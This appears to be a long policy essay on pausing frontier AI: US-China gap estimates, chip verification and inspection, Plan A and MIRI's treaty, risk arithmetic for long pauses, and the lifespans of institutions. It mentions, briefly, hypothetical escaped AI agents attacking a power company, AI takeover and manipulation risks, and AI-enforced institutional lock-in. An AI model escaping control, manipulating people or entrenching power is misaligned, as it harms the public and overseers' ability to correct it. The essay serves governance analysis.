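Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from about three months to a year. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and Amodei puts the overall gap at six to twelve. The estimates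 differ partly because Raschka used general benchmark scores and left out the stronger models that American companies haven't released. On any of these estimates, a complete American halt lasting more than a year would probably erase the American lead, even if Chinese companies slowed somewhat for lack of American models to learn from.

China's public position is milder than Bessent's remark suggests, but it is far from an offer to slow down. Xi Jinping told his American hosts in September that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to achieve AGI. If he is right, China would give up less by slowing frontier AI development than many Americans assume. But its policy could change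 if AGI seemed within reach, and some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, already pursue AGI openly.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange on risks and benefits by November. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

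The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because one side can decline to respond, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

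Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and signed their first limits on missiles in 1972. The hotline didn't limit any weapons or cause those treaties, but it shows that rivals can start with something small while they negotiate larger agreements.

### What could inspectors check?

Developers train frontier models on chips that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The brief also warns against relying on developers' reports about themselves. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then check what people were doing with them.

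Rivals could trace chips through sales records, electricity use and surprise visits. To check what the chips were being used for, they could attach recording devices to a data centre's network cables and rerun a random sample of its work on chips they trust. If 1% of the jobs were secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors who reran 300 random jobs would have a 95% chance of picking at least one forbidden job. They would still have to recognise it as forbidden, and be sure that the owner hadn't kept jobs out of the records.

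Engineers have begun testing such equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware firm with a commercial interest in the idea, describes its pilot, which covers one rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US to help build a fully verifiable data centre while extending its lead over China. That seems sensible, because the US could do the engineering before deciding whether it wanted a deal.

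### Four precedents

| Agreement | What outsiders could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Nuclear material and plants that countries declare | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but Iraq hid a weapons programme and North Korea built a bomb |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory, 1954 | The work itself, since members share the site and publish the results | Members made major discoveries together, but never had to give up research elsewhere |
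| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | Production, trade and the amount of each chemical in the air | Countries phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | Almost nothing, because it has no inspectors | The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme |

Ozone-destroying chemicals were easier to police than AI because they can be detected in the air, while a hidden training run leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. The ban was also easier to follow because companies had substitutes for most of the chemicals and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch.

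Inspectors could enforce limits on large training runs much more easily than limits on research. Large runs need many AI chips, which only a few factories can make and which, like uranium, are hard to hide in dangerous quantities. Research on algorithms is harder to police for the same reasons as research on germs: a small group can do it almost anywhere, and the same knowledge has peaceful uses.

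Some people want a "CERN for AI", in which countries would develop frontier models together. Its members would have less reason to race one another, but it would not slow countries outside it. It would also put the most powerful AI in a single institution.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, summarises the evidence on non-military AI each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together, and its first two meetings are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre or limit a training run, and the US voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel could still help if American and Chinese experts endorsed the same account of the dangers, since rivals can more easily agree to stop racing when they fear the same disaster.

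### Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls the US–China deal in *AI 2040* Plan A. It is a recommendation, and its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The deal would work like this:

1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They declare their large data centres, take joint control of new chip sales and trace the existing chips. The project expects them to find 98.5%, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports.
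2. They stop all new training while they negotiate the details, though companies keep serving customers with existing models.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's inspectors can visit. Monitoring equipment adds perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.
4. Training resumes below a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. Companies publish their research, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier.
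5. In the mid-2030s they halt again, at AI about as good as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. They build superintelligence around 2040 if that work succeeds, and can extend the halt if it doesn't.

Companies keep adding chips throughout, partly so that they can use safer but less efficient methods. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worked out how dangerous the resulting compute overhang could be. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

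The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's. New chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy or disable the other's new chips, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

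Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking, but here it might stop a country from enforcing the deal. If the US cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the US would destroy China's. By then the two sides might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would wipe out most of their economies. China might prefer to race. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, replies that the damage ought to be enormous, so that countries would accept it only to prevent something worse. That explains why nobody would destroy data centres over a trade dispute, but it gives less reason to expect enforcement from a government that only half believes in the danger and has a day to decide.

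Davidson leans towards stopping the growth of compute instead and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that went badly, countries could add chips later, which is much easier than persuading them to destroy chips they already have. The drawback is that secret projects can steal software more easily than chips.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, and puts the chance that a secret project overtakes it, or is about to, at around 20%. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries adopt the plan. These numbers are guesses, but a 50% chance of failure is serious enough that nobody should judge the plan only by how well it would work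 if everyone stuck to it.

The deal would also help China far more than the US. By Davidson's account, the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would get American algorithms as well. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would reject such terms, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as a way of holding China back. Finding terms both would accept may be the hardest problem, because inspectors can only check compliance with a deal that countries have already made.

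### A treaty to stop sooner

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The deal would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if needed. The US and China would lead a coalition and recruit other countries with benefits or, if necessary, sanctions.

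The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training. Smaller training runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train another like it, though people could still use existing models.

Governments would then track down the chips. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

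The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. Developers of narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that developers could train it without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s would take at least two years to train that model today, but after four years of better algorithms they could train an equally capable one in a few weeks.

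Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These measures would still be the weakest part of the treaty, for the same reason that biological weapons are hard to police.

Scher and colleagues expect the main threats to come from countries outside the treaty and from secret government projects inside it. Leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence first. Someone could also discover a way to build it with little compute. And since the treaty leaves the chips intact, a country that openly broke the treaty might move too fast for others to stop.

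They thought the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it at once, but warned that limits on training would no longer be enough when AI could do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors would then also have to control how people used existing models. That point may already have arrived, given METR's findings at Anthropic.

### Secret projects, concentrated power and lost benefits

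Both plans account for cheating. One of Plan A's authors estimates that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Kokotajlo argues that this doesn't make a deal pointless. If so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the biggest companies could do it in months with the chips they have now, so racing would be even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good reason to think a deal may be safer than a race, but not that it would last, because a small project could still succeed if it had decades.

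A deal would also give a few governments great power. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse systems for tracking chips and researchers, but answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Plan A spreads AI among many companies, but the US and China would still set the limits, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes other countries' role as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Davidson fears that if the deal broke down, China could become dominant and its leader a global dictator, though he thinks Plan A increases this risk by less than it reduces the risk of an AI takeover.

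Lost benefits are a bigger objection to the treaty than to Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, people would spend 20 years finding uses for it, with effects as large as the internet's. But treatments that depend on stronger general models might be delayed for decades. Under Plan A, Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035, and the scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year. These predictions depend on the same forecasts of extremely powerful AI that make the danger seem urgent. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology should doubt both the benefits and the danger, and would have little reason to accept foreign inspectors in every large data centre.

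## Would the transition take years, decades or centuries?

Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would both lengthen the transition, meaning the period from today's AI to a stable world in which AI far exceeds human ability. Choosing how long the transition should take is different from forecasting how long it would take if nobody tried to slow it down. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years may still want humanity to take two hundred years to reach it.

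### If nobody slows it down

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't stepped in. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding says that if AI ever comes to dominate the world, it could do so gradually, over many decades or even centuries. His idea of AI dominance is broad enough to include a future in which people keep power but upgrade their own brains until most of their intelligence is artificial.

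Vinding doubts that AI will set off runaway progress in AI research, partly because of an argument by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel used computers to design faster chips, which made its next computers better at designing chips. That loop ran for decades, yet Intel grew more slowly as it got larger. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many agents writing software, the supply of chips and energy would soon limit progress, and that supply depends on the whole economy. He also thinks trends in computer hardware and economic growth make a sudden change unlikely.

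Evidence from 2026, such as METR's findings at Anthropic and the jump in the Remote Labor Index, counts against Vinding on capabilities. The comparison with Intel also looks weaker now, because Intel's computers did calculations for its engineers, while AI agents do much of the engineers' own work. But Vinding's point about chips still holds. Developers were rapidly adding compute throughout this period, so nobody has seen what AI agents could achieve with a fixed supply of it.

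His argument about dominance is stronger. Even software companies have been slow to turn AI coding into more output, and courts, armies and parliaments change more slowly. Unless an AI seized power, decades could pass between the first superintelligence and a world that AI mostly runs. A transition lasting centuries is less plausible, unless people choose one or progress stops for a reason nobody has yet identified.

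A slow transition could still go wrong. Vinding points out that values could also become locked in during slow growth, and that people may tolerate harmful changes that happen gradually. But he suspects a good outcome is more likely when growth is slow.

### A permanent task or a few decisive decades?

People in AI safety often ask each other, "What are your timelines?" The researcher Stephen Casper objects to the question in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) because it suggests that humanity will succeed or fail at one critical moment, while he expects work on AI safety never to end.

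Casper argues that if powerful AI arrives and humanity survives, either a small group will monopolise it or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, since no country dominated the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. If AI spreads, some developers will sooner or later be reckless or malicious. Alignment won't help against them, because an aligned system does what its operator wants. Nuclear reactors and bombs nearly always work as their users intend, but nuclear war is still possible. He therefore wants governments to build their own expertise, make companies more open and accountable, and prepare for disasters.

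Others have reached similar views. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats superintelligence as one case of a recurring challenge that has also included genetic engineering and climate change. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares alignment to running an economy, which central banks have to keep adjusting because no country has made itself immune to recessions. Permanent alliances are also rare. The few examples, such as Monaco's with France, mostly join very unequal partners, and humanity would probably be the weaker partner in an alliance with AI.

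Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied to Casper that safety needs both good methods and people who use them. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate containment, but inventing better containment is still worthwhile. Casper agreed that alignment methods are worth having, but thought that existing ones were more likely than not already good enough. He wrote this before the break-ins of 2026, which make that claim much harder to believe.

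Another commenter rejected the idea of a never-ending task and expected a "highly pivotal period of at most a few decades", during which humanity hands control to far more capable minds, possibly AI systems or enhanced people. These minds would solve coordination problems so much better that today's institutional troubles would hardly matter. Casper suspected that this meant letting a small regime take over. The commenter denied it, saying that institutions would change as they had with democracy and the internet, and that what matters is whether they make good decisions.

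More intelligence would help rivals design inspections and draft treaties, but it wouldn't give them the same aims, and they could still be caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The critic concedes that some institutional problems will remain, but expects people alive today to have little influence over them. If the critic is right, the institutions of the next few decades matter even more than Casper thinks, because their mistakes may be permanent.

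The critic saw only a small chance of a pause lasting centuries. If people did choose one, Casper would be right about how long ordinary human institutions have to keep working, whatever happened afterwards. One reader found Casper's outlook exhausting but plausible, particularly for anyone who thinks survival depends on a fairly long pause.

### How long should people make it take?

Plan A's ten-year delay would hardly feel slow to the people living through it. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans are in paid work in the scenario.

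The cryptographer Wei Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, thinks some problems would probably need a pause of several decades, even if no AI ever tried to take over:

- People may have to understand consciousness before they can tell how to treat AI systems well.
- AI may naturally concentrate power in a few hands, and there may be no good remedy.
- To protect people from manipulation by AI, philosophers may first have to work out what makes a philosophical argument a good one. Judging by their progress on similar questions, that could take decades.

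According to one reply, even decades might not be enough. Philosophers have discussed consciousness for centuries without agreeing, so a pause that lasted until they found an answer might never end.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They would like to use the delay to produce people clever enough to build it safely.

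### Smarter people first

On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that aligning superintelligence is probably possible in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who would have to get it right on the first critical try. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that smarter people might succeed. They would be "pre-aligned", because they would share other people's basic motives and could explain their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most promising non-AI approach they know of, but they want humanity to explore several.

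*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) defends human intelligence amplification, or HIA, with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would lower existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. The argument is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out how people would use the extra intelligence. During a pause, some very clever people would work on alignment, while others might discover how to build superintelligence with a few smuggled chips.

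Beren Millidge argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that highly enhanced people could be more dangerous than AI. The usual plan is to select embryos for genes linked to intelligence over several rounds, which in theory might produce people with IQs above 300. Millidge thinks scientists would need huge advances in neuroscience to get even as much control over such minds as developers have over today's AI.

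Part of this dispute is about how much enhancement people have in mind. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend "modestly smarter humans" with ordinary brains and emotions. *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. People that smart already exist, but nobody has ever met someone with an IQ of 300. Millidge's warning is a good reason to stop at the smaller gain, though parents and governments might not want to.

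Enhancing human intelligence would also be slow. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years, which is probably too late unless AI development pauses. If it does pause and embryo selection works soon, a first group might be at work by the middle of the century, so the plan is a reason for a delay of a few decades. However, nobody could oblige the children to become alignment researchers. Waiting for most of humanity to reach genius level before deciding about AI would take much longer, perhaps a century or two.

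### What would a 200-year pause cost?

One participant in a LessWrong exchange suggested spending 200 years on improving civilisation's wisdom and decision-making before anyone builds superintelligence. Another agreed that this would be worthwhile if it worked, but estimated a 1% to 3% risk of existential catastrophe each decade from other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, is at the bottom of that range.

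Over 200 years, a background risk of 1% a decade compounds to about 18%, because humanity's chance of getting through all 20 decades is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 3% a decade, the total risk is 46%.

Let S be the chance of surviving the wait, r₀ the risk of launching superintelligence now, and r₁ the risk of launching it afterwards. Suppose, as in Binder's model, that a successful launch ends the background risk and that only humanity's survival counts. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − r₀, and waiting succeeds with probability S·(1 − r₁). Waiting is better when:

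r₁ < 1 − (1 − r₀)/S

| Background risk per decade | Total over 200 years | If AI risk is 20% now, it must fall below | If AI risk is 50% now, it must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% | 39% |
| 2% | 33% | Waiting is never better | 25% |
| 3% | 46% | Waiting is never better | 8% |
| 3% for 50 years, then half as much in each later 50 years | 25% | Waiting is never better | 34% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 15% | 47% |

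Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% has little reason to want a 200-year pause unless the world is already fairly safe or would quickly become so. Yudkowsky and Soares think an early launch would almost certainly kill everyone, so they should accept such a pause even at a background risk of 3% a decade.

A shorter pause might also be better than either an immediate launch or a 200-year pause. In the case where Binder's model favours a 39-year wait, waiting 200 years instead would cut humanity's chance of reaching safety from 95% to 82%, because nearly all the AI risk would be gone long before the 200 years ended. A pause of two centuries makes more sense if safety research is extremely slow, or if the pause is for work that takes generations, such as making governments wiser.

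A participant in the exchange went further, arguing that a 1,000-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by a single percentage point. Bostrom's 2003 argument allows even longer delays, but only because it leaves out the background risk that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. At 1% a decade, that risk would reach 63% over 1,000 years. Raising the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 81% would justify the delay only if the background risk were below about 0.012% a decade, roughly an eightieth of that rate.

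### Would the waiting world become safer?

The person who estimated the background risk also doubted that civilisation would be any saner in a century. Another participant replied that a world able to keep up a pause for centuries, without tyranny or economic collapse, could probably prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics too. Natural disasters and a slide into authoritarian rule would still threaten it, but the total risk might be much lower. The last row of the table shows how much difference a lower risk would make.

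The reply is convincing if the pause lasts all 200 years, but people who start a pause can't know that it will. One participant imagined a treaty that works until the political order behind it collapses and the surviving states race for superintelligence. In that case, building superintelligence earlier, under stable governments, would have been safer.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that launching now carries a 50% risk and that a pause has an even chance of lasting. If the pause lasts, the risk from AI falls to 10%. If it collapses into a race, the risk rises to 80%. The average risk with a pause is therefore 45%, five points lower than launching now, and a background risk of just 6% over the two centuries would cancel most of that gain. How long a pause is likely to hold therefore matters as much as its ideal length.

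Nearly everyone alive today would die before a 200-year pause ended, unless medicine greatly extended lifespans without superintelligence. The person-affecting view therefore gives them almost no reason to accept such a pause, and one participant expected a 1,000-year pause to lose a vote.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed an even longer wait for a different purpose. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there. It would then begin the *long reflection* and take no irreversible steps until it had finished. MacAskill has suggested that the reflection could last a million years.

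Safety has to come first in this plan because even small risks compound over time. A 0.01% risk of extinction each decade would leave humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years.

Supporters of the idea disagree about whether superintelligence should come before or after the reflection. Building it might be one of the irreversible steps, but it might also help people think. Critics have raised three main objections to the proposal.

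A long reflection would be unstable because of competition. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition caused some of the largest changes in history, such as the rise of agriculture, without anyone choosing them. A long reflection would face the same pressure, since any group that stopped reflecting and began to expand could outgrow those that waited. Assadi thinks three things could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. He doubts people could stop it without at least one of these.

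A world government that made everyone wait would have to stop every group from acting early, for centuries or longer, and its leaders could use the same power to impose their own answer. Defensive technology of the kind Buterin wants looks safer in this respect, because groups that can protect themselves have less need to keep up with their neighbours. But it may not be enough if the first group to expand into space could take most of the resources there.

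Others think a long reflection is unnecessary. Casper's critic would presumably leave much of the thinking to more capable minds, and an AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could do a thousand years of thinking in one year. But people would have to trust that AI before they accepted its conclusions, and Dai's worry about manipulation applies here. A more persuasive version of the objection is that people have always argued about how to live together while getting on with their lives, and can keep doing so as long as they avoid irreversible decisions. They would have to rule out permanent dictatorships and irreversible claims to other star systems, but they could still cure diseases and revise their views.

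## How can institutions last for generations without becoming rigid?

A 200-year pause would need governments to pay inspectors to watch the chips for all 200 years. Researchers have measured how long several kinds of institution last, and most kinds last far less than 200 years.

### How long do institutions last?

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 new national constitutions between 1789 and 2006. It treats a constitution as ended when a country suspends it or replaces it without following its own amendment rules. By that definition, half of all constitutions end within 18 years and only 19% last 50.

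Companies disappear even faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used sales reports to follow more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009. About half disappeared within ten years, and old companies were roughly as likely to disappear in any given year as young ones. Many of the companies that disappeared hadn't failed. Mergers and takeovers accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%.

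States last longer, with an average lifespan of about 200 years among the 324 premodern states studied by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for the first two centuries and then levelled off. But Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, warns that "ending" can mean anything from total collapse to a change of rulers, as when one Chinese dynasty replaced another. He also mentions an earlier study of 42 empires, which found that old ones were no more likely to end than young ones.

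These figures give a rough chance of lasting 200 years, if the yearly risk never changes. When half of a group of institutions survive for h years, the share that survive for 200 is (1/2)^(200/h). For constitutions, 200 years is about 11 periods of 18 years, so the number halves about 11 times and roughly one in 2,200 is left. (For states, the starting figure is an average of 200 years, so the share is e^(−200/200).)

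| Institution | Typical lifespan | Chance of lasting 200 years at constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | Half end within 18 years | 1 in 2,200 |
| Listed companies | Half disappear within 10 years | 1 in a million |
| Premodern states | 200 years on average | 37% |

The assumption of a constant yearly risk fits companies best. It predicts that 15% of constitutions reach the age of 50, but 19% actually do, so a constitution's chance of reaching 200 is probably somewhat better than the table suggests. Small differences in yearly risk also change the odds greatly over two centuries. Daepp and colleagues put a company's chance of reaching 200 at about one in a billion, because they used a yearly risk that implies a half-life of seven years instead of ten.

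To have a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, an institution would need a yearly risk of ending of about 0.05%, roughly a seventieth of the risk for a typical constitution. A long pause would also need several institutions to last at once. If a treaty, the American government's support for it and the Chinese government's support for it each had a 90% chance of lasting, and the three were independent, the chance that all three lasted would be 73%.

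### What kept the old ones going?

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that had survived in recognisable form since 1520, about 70 of them universities. Universities own property, recruit new people every year and can change what they teach, from theology to physics for example, without closing. But they can be very slow to change. In 1871, Parliament had to force Oxford and Cambridge to open most of their posts to people outside the Church of England.

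Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and drainage, date from the Middle Ages. They tax the people whose land they protect, so those who pay for the work also suffer if the board neglects it. The Netherlands had about 2,600 boards in 1950 and has 21 now, mostly because of mergers. Nearly all of the boards have died by the definition Daepp and colleagues used for companies, but the Dutch have never stopped maintaining their dikes. People who want a pause to last should likewise care more about whether someone is always checking the chips than about whether the same agency does it.

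The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has lasted for 67 years. Its members set aside their rival territorial claims instead of trying to settle them, banned military activity, and agreed to let one another inspect their bases. They had little to gain by breaking it, since Antarctica is remote and nobody has found a way to make much money there. AI is a far harder case, because a country that broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage.

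Drawing lessons from survivors alone is risky. If there have been 100 million companies and each had a one in a million chance of lasting 200 years, about 100 would have done so by luck. Their owners might credit prudence or family loyalty, but plenty of failed companies had those too. Even institutions that have lasted for centuries can fail. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, went into liquidation in 2006. Revolutionary France abolished its universities in 1793, including the University of Paris, which was then about 600 years old.

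Elkins and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing constitutions that lasted with those that didn't. Ease of amendment made one of the largest differences. A constitution that was much easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, while one that was much harder to amend had a 13% chance. Constitutions also lasted longer if courts could reinterpret them. Approval by the public helped in democracies but not in dictatorships, where referendums seldom give people a real choice.

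These are correlations, and calm countries may be more willing to adopt flexible rules. A constitution can also survive because the leader it was supposed to restrain gets it changed. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia won amendments that let them run for re-election. An AI treaty that members could easily amend might last for the same reason, because members loosened its limits each time a powerful member complained.

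### Who represents people not yet born?

An institution can last for centuries and still serve only the people alive at the time. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill think governments neglect the future because officials know little about distant effects, often care less about them and face elections every few years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their work lists four remedies:

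- research institutes inside government that study long-term problems
- *posterity impact statements*, in which officials set out how a proposed law would affect future generations
- a *futures assembly* of citizens who consider policy on behalf of future people
- an upper house of parliament that represents future generations.

The upper house could block laws, while the other bodies would mainly provide information and advice. Critics have asked who would make officials take an impact statement seriously. If anyone could challenge a statement in court, lawsuits might delay useful projects for years. A commenter on *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform* would give the job of enforcement to one agency, so that a government could dismiss its head for unreasonable decisions. But the government could also dismiss the head for decisions it found inconvenient.

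*Institutions for Future Generations* describes another design, which would let a set number of legislators, fewer than half, delay or veto a bill they thought harmful to future generations, though courts could overturn the veto. An opposition party could easily abuse this power, since future people can't complain about being misrepresented.

Three countries have created a commissioner for future generations. Israel's parliament established the post in 2001. The commissioner could demand information from ministries and, in practice, could delay a bill by asking for time to study it. Parliament appointed no successor when the commissioner's term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate complaints and go to court over environmental damage. In 2012, under a new constitution, Viktor Orbán's government merged the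 office into the general ombudsman's and made the commissioner a deputy with fewer powers.

Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why they won't, but the commissioner can't overrule them. This is the weakest of the three offices on paper and the only one that still has its original form. Three cases are too few to show that weakness saved it, and Hungary's government was changing many other institutions at the same time. Still, if a government closes any such office, the people it protects can't vote against that government.

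### Could an institution last too well?

Institutions have always depended on people, who die, quarrel and change their minds. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI could remove this limit and allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. It would work like this:

1. *Store the goals.* The founders train an AI to judge new cases as they would, which preserves far more detail than a written constitution. They keep copies in different places and follow the majority if the copies disagree. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year, and someone repairs the damaged ones annually. With three copies, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same year is about 3 in a million, and with five it is about 1 in 100 million.
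2. *Build AI systems that pursue those goals.* This is easier than aligning superintelligence, because AI at about the human level would be enough. An institution with no serious rivals could also take its time and use slow, expensive methods of checking.
3. *Prevent drift.* AI systems have to keep learning about a changing world, and this might change what they want. The institution can reset them often, have them supervise one another and ask a fresh copy of the original to decide hard cases. As a last resort, it can forbid research or ideas that lead its systems to doubt the goals.
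4. *Stop outsiders from interfering.* If the institution already dominates the world's armies and economy, loyal AI systems can do all its essential work. They can also watch for anyone who tries to build weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. A coup becomes very hard when no human soldiers can change sides.

Forethought is confident about storing an institution's goals and defending it against outsiders, but less sure about alignment and drift. That seems right, because majority voting among copies of an AI removes random errors but not flaws that every copy shares, and copies of one AI will share many. The argument also assumes that the institution starts with complete dominance, which no government has ever had. Forethought claims only that such an institution is feasible, and doesn't say how likely anyone is to build one.

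A government could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries, so it wouldn't have to plan for millions of years at the outset. This is a serious worry for anyone designing a long pause, because the pause's enforcers would already have many of the powers a permanent dictatorship needs.

Stability can also protect good things. Forethought suggests an institution that resists all change except through processes people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders would fix the way people make decisions and leave the decisions open.

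### Should AI make public decisions?

People could also gradually lose control of their institutions, without anyone planning it, if governments handed more and more public decisions to AI. Deciding one disability benefit claim is a small task, but an AI that decides every claim in a country is in effect making policy, because any consistent leaning in its judgments affects millions of people. A government could hand over one task after another until AI was running most of the state, even though nobody had voted for that.

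Handing some decisions to AI could still do good, because an AI official might be faster, fairer and harder to bribe than a human one. If so, refusing its help would hurt people. The risk of lock-in depends mostly on whether people could take those decisions back. They would need the legal right to overrule the AI and enough trained staff to do the work without it. Human officials and soldiers also sometimes refuse to carry out orders they think are wrong, and replacing them with AI would remove that safeguard.

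### What do the remedies for rigidity cost?

Every way of making an institution easier to change also makes it easier to weaken.

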